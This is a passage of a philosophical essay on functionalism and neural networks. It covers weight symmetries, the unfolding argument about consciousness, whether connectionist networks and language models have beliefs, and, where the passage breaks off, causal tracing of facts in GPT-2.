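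Pelczar's evolutionary argument starts from the premise that brains evolved to think. Natural selection favored brains for the behavior they produce, which depends on their input-output properties. Pelczar concludes that thinking consists in having those properties. Pelczar acknowledges the possible reply that thinking is instead the internal process that gives a brain these properties, and answers the main reasons for requiring such a process. For example, one objection is that the workbook is extremely inefficient. Pelczar answers that an animal that uses a lot of energy to keep its temperature steady is still regulating it.

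Another objection to the workbook is that someone wrote all its responses in advance. Pelczar imagines a demon who writes down every possible stage of a person's brain before the person is born, and later uses these notes to push the brain from each stage to the next. The person would still have beliefs, so writing things in advance doesn't rule them out. But the example is not quite enough to defend the workbook, because the demon puts a whole brain, with all its interacting parts, into each new state, while a sheet contains only a list of responses.

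Interpretationists have a different reason to accept the lookup machine. They hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires we must attribute to it to make sense of its behavior. The lookup machine and the language model behave alike, so the same attributions make sense of both. Pelczar observes that such theories are as liberal as behaviorism about what can have beliefs. For an interpretationist, the whole-context table includes everything that matters to belief.

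### The unfolding argument

A dispute about consciousness raises the same question for networks with and without loops. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) criticize "causal structure theories", which tie consciousness to how a system's parts interact. These include integrated information theory, with its measure φ, and recurrent processing theory, according to which consciousness requires signals to flow back from later to earlier processing stages.

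Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it ties to people's reports of what they experience.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems with the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems without measuring what happens inside them.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that a measurement of brain activity indicates consciousness, because its connection with consciousness is what they want to discover.

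Suppose surgeons unfold the part of a patient's brain that processes sound by replacing it with a feedforward implant that receives and sends the same nerve signals. The patient says the same things about the sound of rain as before. If proponents of a causal structure theory accept that the patient still hears the rain consciously, the theory is false, because the implant lacks the loops it requires. If they deny this, no experiment can support the denial, so Doerig and colleagues consider the theory unscientific.

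Conversely, they show how to make a feedforward network recurrent without changing its overall function. This involves cutting the network in the middle and inserting a recurrent device with a high φ, followed by a feedforward network that reverses the device's effect. The two additions cancel, much as M⁻¹ and M cancel inside an attention head, but M only changes the coordinates of an existing computation, whereas the inserted device adds a loop.

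Defenders of integrated information theory accept the second premise. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* states that a feedforward system can reproduce the behavior of any discrete recurrent system, but concludes that the copy would be unconscious. The recurrent network and chain that He and colleagues built are an exact example of such a pair at one chosen delay.

Other critics reject the fourth premise. If measurements of brain activity can count as evidence in a test, the argument fails. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that integrated information theory separates consciousness from everything measurable. That would make people's reports of their own experience unreliable, yet the theory's axioms rest on such reports.

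Doerig and colleagues do not identify minds by the network function, though their unfolding argument seems to support doing so. They exempt global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They sketch a feedforward workspace in which each layer copies the contents to the next, so other processes can read them at any stage. But this broadcasting is a feature of the internal organization, and a lookup machine could give the same reports without it. If identical reports count against theories about loops, they should also count against theories about broadcasting.

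*When philosophical nuance matters* points out that integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory might be versions of functionalism, since both allow consciousness in non-biological systems with the right abstract network structure. Defenders of the unfolding argument describe functions at a coarser resolution, so they reject both theories. We therefore can't use the argument to decide which resolution to use for a machine table.

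### The same states, different parts

Even a table of a system's internal states can leave out how its parts interact. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) points out that two systems can go through the same whole-system transitions and still differ in their causal structure. The four-state counter gives a simple example. Suppose two devices each store the count in two bits, but use different codes:

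| Count | Device 1: bits h and l | Device 2: bits u and v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

When device 1 receives a 1, bit l flips, and bit h flips only if l was 1. Bit l alone determines the report, and h has no effect on l, so h is idle.

When device 2 receives a 1, u takes the old value of v, and v takes the opposite of the old value of u. The report is "odd" when the bits differ, so flipping either bit changes the report. In device 1, l influences h but not the reverse, while in device 2, u and v influence each other.

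If each state is a single label, the two devices have the same table. They also show how a machine can work without feedback between its parts. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) mentions a general method for this, the Krohn–Rhodes decomposition, which builds a finite automaton as a cascade of simpler ones.

Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata do distinguish the devices, because they require separate parts that affect one another in specified ways. The same requirement is a reason not to merge states such as (1, 3) and (2, 2) in the network a + ReLU(b − a). Replacing (1, 3) with (2, 2) leaves the output unchanged, but changing either number alone changes the output.

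Reordering hidden units meets this requirement easily, since each unit in one network corresponds to one unit in the other. So does rescaling, which changes only the numbers that the unit's states correspond to. A rotation of the residual stream is harder, because it mixes entries. Take a stream with two entries and the rotation

$$G = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & -0.8\\ 0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation turns the vector (5, 0) into (3, 4). Setting the first entry of the original vector to zero leaves (0, 0). Doing the same in the rotated copy leaves (0, 4), which corresponds to (3.2, 2.4) in the original, so the change removes only part of the first quantity and adds some of the second. If the entries of the stream are the network's parts, the rotated copy is organized differently.

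There is a good case against counting single entries of the residual stream as parts. Once the normalization gains are absorbed into the weight matrices, no operation in a transformer treats any one entry specially. Heads and hidden units add vectors to the stream and read combinations of its entries. Apart from normalization, the direct effect of an earlier component on a later one depends on the product of the matrix that writes to the stream and the matrix that reads from it. Rotating the stream leaves this product unchanged because the rotations of the two matrices cancel.

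If the hidden units and heads are the parts and the stream is the wiring between them, rotating the stream preserves the whole organization, including the result of every intervention on a single part. An activation function acts on each hidden unit separately, so it is reasonable to choose as parts the quantities that a transformer processes separately. The known symmetries are consistent with that choice.

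Chalmers could be read more strictly, as requiring substates to be physical parts. A computer keeps each entry of the stream at its own memory address, but a direction that combines many entries has no address of its own. In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Mallah proposes information-based criteria for deciding which substates are independent. Under criteria like these, a direction in the stream might count as a substate even without its own address.

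### Counting minds by their weights

If the machine table includes the numerical values of the weights, each symmetric copy of a network counts as a separate machine, and the number of machines becomes absurdly large. If each list of weights also defined its own kind of mind, swapping two units would produce a new kind of mind, even though every event in the original computation has an exact counterpart in the new one. Functionalists who ignore whether a state is labeled "S1" or "S2" have no reason to care whether a unit is labeled "unit 1" or "unit 2".

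The problem also arises for a single machine. The order of the list depends on how we number the units, and we can renumber them without touching the computer. If every list that describes the machine under some numbering defined a mind, one running model would have an astronomical number of minds. A defender could say that only the order in the stored file counts, but the program could store the rows backwards and read them backwards too. One could also identify the mind with the physical state of the chip, but that would be a version of the brain-state theory that functionalism was meant to replace.

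How many minds, or subjects, one AI system supports is a different and more serious question. Chalmers has recently asked it, according to Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. The candidates include the model itself, each piece of hardware that runs it, each conversation's "thread" of memory and context, and a "virtual instance" that can persist across conversations. Choosing among them depends on what is running and what it retains, and renumbering units affects neither.

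The weights matter more if the machine table includes learning, because they are then part of the state and each training step is a transition to new weights. Copies with reordered units still have isomorphic tables, because training commutes with reordering. Rescaled copies do not match under the same renaming, because they can compute different functions after one ordinary training step. A rotation is compatible with plain gradient descent but not with Adam, which adjusts the size of each parameter's step separately. So a symmetry can amount to a renaming when we describe the model only as it runs, but not when we also describe how it learns. However, the model doesn't learn in this way during ordinary use.

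### Programs as points in a smooth space

A machine table is discrete, while weights can change gradually. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, connect the two by embedding the codes of Turing machines in a smooth space of "noisy" codes. The ordinary machines are critical points of a standard measure of loss on this space, the negative log-likelihood of a statistical model, which means that the loss has zero slope there.

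The parity counter roughly illustrates such a space. In its table, an input of 1 in state 1 leads to state 2. If that input instead leads to state 2 with probability p and to state 0 with probability 1 − p, every report stays correct for any p, because both states are even. At p = 1 the device is the four-state counter. At p = 0 it never reaches states 2 and 3, so it is the two-state device with two idle states. Varying p from 1 to 0 therefore traces a continuous path between two non-isomorphic tables without changing the device's behavior.

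The two ends have different surroundings, however. At p = 0, we can change the rules for states 2 and 3 in any way without causing an error, whereas at p = 1, most changes to those rules would cause wrong reports. Murfet and Troiani show that two algorithms with the same predictive function can also have different local geometries in the space they study, and they relate this geometry to how errors affect the machine's internal workings.

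Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over codes and updates it with data. Two codes with the same predictive function fit the data equally well, but one may have more codes near it that are almost perfect, so the region around it has more total probability. The posterior can therefore give one algorithm more probability than another with identical outputs.

When choosing a machine table, we can use this to distinguish algorithms without relying on what we call their states. For example, the local learning coefficient from the third section has the same value at symmetric copies of a network but can differ between two methods of computing the same function. It can't distinguish every pair of methods, however. Exchanging the two inputs turns b + ReLU(a − b) into a + ReLU(b − a), so if the data distribution is symmetric in a and b, the geometry around the two networks is the same.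 The theorem is also about Turing machine codes, and the algorithms in a trained language model may not correspond to such clearly separate points.

### A file that a program reads

Treating the weights as data makes too few distinctions, the opposite problem from counting their exact values. The general program that reads the weights has the same table whether the model is trained or has random weights and produces gibberish. If mental states depended on this table alone, the weights would make no difference to them. A functionalist can avoid this by considering the program and weights together, but then it is unclear whether the machine has the network's organization or only simulates it.

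Block raised a similar question in 1978 with a robot that has your body but a head full of little men. A card on the wall shows the current state, and lights show the inputs. Each man handles one cell of the machine table that describes you. One man, for example, waits until the card shows G and light 17 is on, then presses output button 191 and changes the card to M. Together, the men realize your table. Block found it implausible that the system would have your mental states, and used the example to argue that functionalists attribute minds to too many systems.

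One clerk could replace the men and look up each cell in a book that contains your table. The clerk would follow a short list of rules for reading, pressing buttons and changing the card. The system would realize both the table for those rules and your table, just as the four-position wheel realizes both the counter's table and the two-state one. Likewise, a computer can run a general program and also go through the steps of a particular network, so the data reading does not exclude the layer-activation table.

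Some philosophers would still give priority to the lower level. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a computer that predicts your behavior by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Block thinks that when you do philosophy, the computer only calculates particle paths to mimic you. One might similarly say that a computer running a language model only multiplies matrices. But Block's computer imitates a person who exists separately, whereas a trained network usually exists only as a file and the calculations programs do with it.

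*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* holds that a digital computer could in principle reproduce every function a conscious human performs and still experience nothing, or nothing like what we experience, because of its physical organization. On that view, the causal structure of the chip matters to consciousness, and neither the weights nor the layer steps can replace it. Miłkowski, in *Beyond Formal Structure*, argues on different grounds that a theory of computation must take account of the causal structure of physical computers, which abstract models of computation leave out. Neither argument implies that the general program alone is the right machine table for a particular model's beliefs.

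### How much detail does a role need?

Which table to choose depends partly on how much detail a mental state's causal role includes. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that it includes a lot. The functions of a brain limit what it can be made of, so minds may be much harder to realize in other materials than Putnam supposed. For example, being grayish-pink is not a function of the brain, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does.

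Part of the difficulty is that brain cells do more than send electrical signals. Their metabolism is closely tied to their information processing, and a cell's activity can change how it responds later. Cao therefore suggests counting a unit's internal changes among its outputs. Speed is also part of the role of many mental states, because they have to keep pace with other processes and the environment.

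Cao separates the form of an answer from the process that produces it. A chess program can show its move on a screen or speak it aloud, because we can translate either into a move on the board. That doesn't mean any material could carry out the process that found the move. Cao is more optimistic that different materials could produce specific abilities under restricted conditions, where fewer properties matter.

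Cao also objects to the lookup machine on functionalist grounds. She argues that, given the actual laws of nature, nothing built that way could have the right functional organization, so Block's description of it is mistaken. This doesn't answer Block's claim about logical possibility, but it gives functionalists who care about actual systems a reason to set the machine aside.

Symmetric copies of a language model meet a much stricter standard of equivalence than the lookup machine does. They can run on the same chip in nearly the same time, and each step of one corresponds to a step of the other. They could differ in rounding or in further training, but otherwise they hardly count as different ways of realizing a mental state. Separately trained models are a better test of multiple realizability, because their steps may not match under any renaming.

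Chandaria and colleagues organize disagreements about consciousness by the level of detail that is essential in each theory. Their five levels are behavior, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organization of a living body, and the relation between the body and its environment. The whole-context table belongs to the behavioral level, and the layer steps belong to the computational level. Integrated information theory requires the intrinsic causal structure. In their illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models are conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, and much of this range comes from how much importance one gives each level. They present these figures to show how much the assumptions matter, not as an estimate.

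Functionalists disagree about whether common sense or science should set the level. Block distinguishes those who define mental states through common-sense psychology from those who rely on a scientific theory, which may refer to signals inside the nervous system. Common sense connects a belief about rain with umbrellas and wet clothes, but not with anything like an attention head, so it can rule out few of the candidate tables. A scientific theory might rule out more by requiring particular processing steps.

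No such theory is detailed enough yet to supply a complete table for a belief. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, distinguish a strict sense of implementation, which requires a full specification in advance, from the looser sense common in cognitive science. A network strictly implements the steps its own weights define. But researchers who claim it implements "cognitive control" or a "language of thought" usually have in mind only a partial description, which two networks with different layer tables could both fit.

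## If different weights can carry the same belief, what is the belief?

Two networks can both answer "true" to "Dogs have fur" even though their weights look nothing alike. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued from this that if human memory works like certain neural networks, nobody believes anything. They took no position on whether it does. Someone who is sure that people have beliefs can therefore use the same argument against those networks as models of human memory.

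### What common sense assumes about beliefs

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Ramsey and colleagues treat it as a theory that makes three assumptions about beliefs, which they call propositional modularity:

- Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and have forgotten nothing else.
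- Beliefs have contents, and psychological generalizations refer to those contents. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. A predicate that is fit for lawlike generalizations of this kind is called projectable.
- Beliefs cause actions and other beliefs, and the same belief can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. He could infer that the butler is lying from either belief or from both, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which it was.

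Earlier psychological models of memory fit these assumptions. In a semantic network, each fact has its own node, with labeled links to concepts such as "dogs" and "fur", so deleting that node removes only that fact.

Ramsey and colleagues had in mind a different kind of model, one that spreads information widely over its weights and whose hidden units have no everyday meaning. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, says the variables in such models stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. The modeler must also offer the network as a theory of psychology, because a network that only modeled how brain tissue implements a semantic network would not count against the existence of beliefs.

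### Sixteen facts in 73 numbers

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to classify sixteen sentences as true or false. Ten were true and six were false. The network has 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output, which makes 64 + 4 weights and 4 + 1 biases, or 73 parameters. Eight inputs code the subject of a sentence and eight code the rest. "Dogs" is coded as 11000011 and "have fur" as 00001111. Training stopped once the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for two sentences outside its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

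Network A uses many weights and all its hidden units to produce each answer, and the same ones help produce other answers, so no single part holds the fact that dogs have fur. *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (Calvo Garzon, 1999) quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who compares two ways of storing sentences. One is to write each sentence on a slip of paper and keep the slips in a drawer. The other is to turn each sentence into a pot of colored ink and pour all the pots into one vat of water.

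Network B learned the same sixteen sentences as Network A and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differ from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponds to the added fact. Training on a few more or fewer sentences would give another set of weights. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that the networks that store "Dogs have fur" share no projectable feature that connectionist theory can describe. To a connectionist, these networks are only a "chaotically disjunctive set", whereas common sense treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind.

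Beliefs might still exist even if folk psychology is wrong about them. Ptolemy was wrong about the planets, but nobody concluded that there are no planets. Physicists did conclude that there is no caloric, the fluid that was supposed to carry heat, because nothing in the new theory resembled it. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would turn out to be like caloric, though they admit that such decisions are judgment calls.

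They also answer three attempts to find beliefs in the network after all.

The facts might have a hidden discrete encoding. A word processor can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knows the system can still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding such an encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to their critics to show that one is likely.

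People hold thousands of beliefs at once and can keep one, such as that kangaroos are marsupials, for years. This counts against the idea that a belief might be a pattern of hidden activations. "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) in Network A, but the pattern exists only while the network processes that sentence, and the network can have only one pattern at a time.

Finally, a belief might be the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. Dispositions do last, but the same weights underlie all of Network A's dispositions. Ramsey and colleagues therefore see no way to say that one disposition was active in an inference while another was idle, as Clouseau's case requires.

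### The 384 copies of Network A

Some of the differences between networks that store the same facts come only from symmetry. If Network A's hidden units are logistic (sigmoid), as was usual at the time, the sign reversal from the second section applies to each one. It changes a unit's activation from h to 1 − h, and adjusting the outgoing weight and output bias compensates for this. Each of the four units can be reversed or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the units can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways, so 16 × 24 = 384 weight settings compute the same function.

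There are no others, provided that no unit is idle and no two are duplicates or mirror images. The logistic function is a shifted and rescaled tanh, so Sussmann's theorem from the third section applies. But the theorem requires the networks to agree on all possible numerical inputs. If they only have to agree on the sentences, more weight changes are possible. For example, inputs 1 and 2 are on in every sentence, so moving any amount of weight from one to the other changes no answer.

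The copies have different activation patterns. If the numbers in (21, 75, 73, 12) are percentages, reversing the first unit turns its 21 into 79, and swapping the first two units then gives (75, 79, 73, 12). But the distance between the patterns for any two sentences is the same in all 384 copies. Reordering the units only reorders the terms in the distance formula, and reversing a unit changes the difference h − h′ to (1 − h) − (1 − h′), which has the same square.

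The 384 copies therefore share every invariant, and one short rule generates them. The class is orderly, although a list of its weights would look chaotic to someone who did not know the rule. For their argument, Ramsey and colleagues need networks that are not symmetric copies, such as A and B. They compared these two without matching up the hidden units, so differences in order and sign may account for part of the disorder they saw. Matching the units could not remove all of the disorder, because the two networks learned different sets of sentences.

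### A feature that all the networks share

Separately trained networks that store a fact do have something in common that connectionist theory can describe. It is easiest to see in a network without hidden units. A logistic output is above 0.9 when its total input is above ln 9, or about 2.2. "Dogs have fur" turns on inputs 1, 2, 7, 8 and 13 to 16, so the network stores the fact exactly when

$$w_1+w_2+w_7+w_8+w_{13}+w_{14}+w_{15}+w_{16}+b > 2.2$$

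The weight settings that satisfy this lie on one side of a flat boundary.

Such a simple network could not learn all sixteen sentences. "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have scales" are true, while "Fish have legs" and "Dogs have scales" are false. The two true sentences together turn on the same inputs as the two false ones, so without hidden units the total inputs for each pair would have the same sum. But the sum has to be above 4.4 for the true pair and below −4.4 for the false pair. Network A solves this with its hidden units, and the condition for storing "Dogs have fur" becomes

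$$v_1h_1+v_2h_2+v_3h_3+v_4h_4+c > 2.2$$

where each h is a hidden unit's activation on that sentence, each v is that unit's outgoing weight, and c is the output bias. The boundary is now curved, but there is still a single condition, and every network of this design that stores the fact meets it.

Smolensky replied to Ramsey and colleagues in a paper on the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology, subtitled "A case for belief". Whether an inequality like the one above is projectable depends on what it can predict. It guarantees a network's answer to one sentence. Someone who believes that dogs have fur will also expect to find hairs on the sofa, but the inequality doesn't predict what else a network would do with the fact.

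### Does a belief need a part of its own?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that common sense treats beliefs as discrete causes but denies that they need discrete parts in the network. Egan compares a belief to the gene for sickle cell anemia, which plays a distinct role in molecular genetics even though the complex of chemical structures that realizes it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Nobody infers from this that the gene doesn't cause the disease. Similarly, a belief can be discrete in psychology even if connectionist theory has no name for whatever realizes it.

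On Egan's "minimalist" reading, folk psychology treats beliefs as internal states with certain typical causes and effects, and leaves open how they are realized. Children can competently explain people's behavior by age six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have views about cognitive architecture. Even on this reading, a robot whose limbs Martians moved by remote control would not be acting on beliefs of its own, however human its behavior looked.

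Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, tried to refute the argument with a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though its realization is distributed.

Network A allows such an addition too. Input 9 is off in all sixteen sentences, so the four weights leading from it have no effect on any of the answers. "Have eggs" turns on inputs 9, 10 and 13, and "have gills" turns on 15 and 16. For each hidden unit, set

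$$w_9 = w_{15}+w_{16}-w_{10}-w_{13}$$

Now "have eggs" contributes exactly as much to each hidden unit as "have gills" does. The network outputs "true" for "Fish have eggs", because it does for "Fish have gills", and "false" for "Cats have eggs". Four of the 73 parameters have changed, and all sixteen old outputs are unchanged. Restoring the four weights removes the new fact.

This removal is as discrete as Henry's forgetting where the keys are, but it works only because no other sentence uses the input for "eggs". The four weights are tied to the word "eggs" more than to a fact about fish, and they are hardly distributed. The same method cannot remove "Dogs have fur", because every input that sentence turns on also occurs in other sentences.

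Haybron (2000) argues in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks* that if there is a problem with citing one stored item to explain what a network does, it arises because the items are superposed (they share the same weights), not because each item is spread over many weights. A fact spread over a hundred weights that stored nothing else would be easy to erase.

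### Clark's clusters and counterfactuals

Clark looked for order in the activations instead of the weights. His example was NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to turn written text into speech sounds. Its developers grouped its hidden activation patterns by repeatedly pairing the closest ones. The vowels formed one large group and the consonants another, with subgroups for similar sounds such as p and b. Networks with different weights might form the same groups. Clark made what he called an empirical bet that all systems complex enough to have beliefs would share such groupings.

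According to Calvo Garzon, Stich and Ted Warfield argued that networks with 80, 800 or 8,000 hidden units can all do NETtalk's job, and that there is no reason to expect all of them to group the sounds alike.

Calvo Garzon himself objects that a group of patterns cannot cause anything, because only the single pattern that occurs at a given time affects the output. Clark had anticipated this and pointed out that chemistry also groups different physical structures into types and states causal laws about the types. Calvo Garzon answers that chemical substances are made of physical parts, while a statistical group is an abstraction. But one can test whether membership in a group matters by replacing a pattern with others. If any pattern from the same group leaves the output the same, and one from outside the group changes it, then the later layer responds to what the group has in common.

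Clark also proposed a way to tell which belief caused an action without finding a separate part for each belief. A person sees a car crash and dials 999. The person would not have dialed without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialed without believing that cats have fur, so only the first belief was a cause.

Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that this test fails when a person has another reason for the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly count the train belief as playing no part in his reasoning. Networks like A add another difficulty, because many weight settings lack a given fact and it is unclear which of them is "the same network without the belief".

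In a later book, Clark argued that common sense requires little of a believer's inner workings, but does require the ability to judge that one has misapplied a concept and some conscious experience involving that concept. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, doubts that his cat could meet the first requirement, although his family has no doubt that the cat has beliefs. He adds that philosophers should find out by experiment what ordinary people think beliefs are, instead of just asserting it.

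By then Stich had also lost confidence in the inference from "common sense is wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". That inference needs a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If the word refers only to things that fit nearly everything common sense says about beliefs, a few mistakes in common sense would mean that there are no beliefs. If it can refer to things that fit very little of what common sense says, one could equally say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen. Stich came to suspect that the claim "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false.

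### Comparing the shapes of activation spaces

Paul Churchland, who had long argued against folk psychology, proposed a way to compare content across networks that Clark's side could use. Suppose two networks learn to recognize faces from four families. In each network, the typical face of each family produces one activation pattern, so there are four points and six distances between them. The points may lie in different places in the two networks but still form the same tetrahedron, turned around. If AB is a distance in one network and A′B′ is the corresponding distance in the other, then

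$$\text{similarity} = 1-\text{average of }\frac{|AB-A'B'|}{AB+A'B'}$$

Identical shapes of the same size score 1. If one is twice as large as the other, every fraction is 1/3 and the score drops to 0.67, so Churchland adds a correction for scale.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that Churchland had no criterion for when networks with different numbers of units and different input codes have similar content. Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell supplied one and tested it. They trained networks with one to ten hidden units to classify colors, using several input codes. For each network, they calculated the distance between its activation patterns for every pair of colors, then correlated these distances between networks. Calvo Garzon reports that the correlations were very high regardless of the number of hidden units.

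That result favors Clark's bet, but on a small scale, and Calvo Garzon calls the dispute with Stich and Warfield a standoff. All the networks learned to classify the same colors in the same way, so we would expect them to place similar colors close together.

Distances also don't fully determine content. Calvo Garzon argues that they allow more than one translation between networks. If the four family faces formed a regular tetrahedron, for instance, all 24 ways of pairing one network's points with the other's would fit equally well, so the distances would not show which point stood for which family.

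A worse problem for beliefs is that the similarity measure cannot distinguish a network that classifies a sentence as true from one that classifies it as false, though it may show that the two sort things in the same way. Suppose we reverse the signs of Network A's four outgoing weights and its output bias, and leave everything else alone. An output of 0.95 becomes 0.05, so the network now classifies "Dogs have fur" as false and "Cats have gills" as true. Its hidden activations have not changed, so its similarity to the original is 1, the maximum.

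Networks with the same function can also have different distances between their hidden representations. Work by Theiss and colleagues on similarity matrices suggests that adding idle units can change the geometry of the hidden layer without affecting any output.

### Four accounts of what the belief is

The replies to Ramsey and colleagues suggest different accounts of what a network's belief that dogs have fur would be. We can compare these accounts by what they imply for a permuted copy of the network, in which the hidden units have changed places, and for a model retrained from new random weights.

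| The belief is | Permuted copy | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| A type of weight setting, with particular values in particular places | Does not have it | Almost certainly does not have it |
| Whatever fills the belief's role in this network | Has it, in the moved weights | Has it if something there fills the role |
| An invariant of the orbit | Has it | Depends on the invariant |
| A disposition of the network function | Has it | Has it if its outputs show the same disposition |

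The first account gives the wrong result for the permuted copy, which differs from the original only in the numbering of its units. If we widen the type to include every weight setting that produces the answer "true" to "Dogs have fur", the copy and the retrained model both qualify. But the account is then the dispositional one, stated as an inequality about weights.

Egan's view fits the second account. It lets each network realize the belief in its own way, as functionalists want. But in Network A, the same 73 numbers fill the role of every belief. If the belief that dogs have fur and the belief that cats have paws were both identical to those numbers, they would be the same belief. A defender of the view has to identify each belief with a different property of the weights, not with the weights themselves.

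The third account ignores exactly the differences that symmetries create, but it is hard to choose the invariant. The complete list of distances between activation patterns is one invariant, but a retrained model would almost never match it exactly, and allowing a tolerance brings back the problem that similarity is not transitive. The list also describes all sixteen sentences at once, whereas a belief concerns one. The network's output for a single sentence is an invariant that concerns only that sentence, but choosing it leads back to the dispositional account.

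On the fourth account, retraining causes no difficulty, but Block's lookup machine would have the belief too. The disposition must also be broader than answering "true" to one sentence. If it includes giving the right answers to paraphrases, drawing sensible inferences and acting suitably, two retrained models may share only part of it, and having the same belief would be a matter of degree. Such partial overlap is a realistic possibility for language models, since the Pythia runs with different seeds often gave different answers to the same questions.

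I doubt common sense has a settled view on that, and a functionalist could accept it. But a functionalist cannot easily accept a disposition with no restriction on what produces it, so the second account remains attractive despite the problem of shared weights.

### Criteria for belief in language models

Some early critics of Network A doubted that anyone could train such a network on thousands of facts. Language models have removed that doubt. Philosophers now ask whether these models have beliefs, and their criteria can be checked against the four accounts.

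*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behavior related to the thing, and the state must play a causal role in that behavior. None of these conditions requires a separate part for each fact, and all of them hold equally for symmetric copies. For example, if a hidden unit is on exactly when the subject of a sentence is a fish, the reversed unit is off exactly then and carries the same amount of information.

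Yetman does not require a representation to produce successful behavior. Someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down gets reliably lost but still has a map. The version of Network A with reversed outgoing weights is similar. It has the same internal representations as the original but uses them to give the opposite answers. So having a representation is not enough for having a belief, and Yetman leaves open whether language models have beliefs.

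In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for representations in a model's activations, which they distinguish from the more permanent weights. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could use the model's activations to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When experimenters altered the activations that encoded a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

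A temporary pattern of activations is suitable for representing a game board that changes with every move. It cannot be a standing belief because, as Ramsey and colleagues argued, people still believe that kangaroos are marsupials when they aren't thinking about it. For lasting facts, the natural candidate for the belief is the weights' disposition to produce the right activations when the subject comes up.

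Ramsey and colleagues objected that nobody could say which of a network's dispositions was active in an inference. Network A makes no inferences, since it goes from a sentence to a verdict through a single hidden layer. Language models have many layers, and Goldstein and Levinstein describe 2025 work that traced the intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On some questions, the model combined separately stored facts in sequence. One can then sensibly ask whether a particular fact contributed to the answer, much as one asks which belief Clouseau used. The facts may still share weights, because distinct steps in a computation don't have to use distinct parts of the parameter list.

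The same work found that many of the model's internal features respond to one concept in English, French and Chinese. This bears on a related argument by Martin Davies, which Egan discusses, that a thinker who has a concept must use one common inner state in all the inferences that involve it, and that distributed networks lack such states. Smolensky had conceded that a network's patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar have only a family resemblance. Features shared across languages are closer to the common states Davies required.

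Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but they consider it undecided whether the models have beliefs and desires, because those also require stable dispositions to act. The main question is whether a model's outputs are consistent enough to be best explained by goals, and the evidence from games is suggestive but not decisive. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in 2025 work cited by Goldstein and Levinstein, argue more directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

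Under either approach, exact copies of a model must count as having the same beliefs, because they would act alike in every situation. Two separately trained models might not, because they could represent the same fact in similar ways while only one of them acts on it consistently enough to count as believing it.

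## Can a belief be found in, or edited at, particular weights?

Ramsey and colleagues left it to their critics to find a discrete encoding of facts in a network's shared weights. Developers of language models have a practical reason to look for one, because they could then correct a single fact without retraining the model. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

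### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenters record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
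3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but copy one recorded vector back in, at one token and one layer. The tracing effect is the resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" over the corrupted run.

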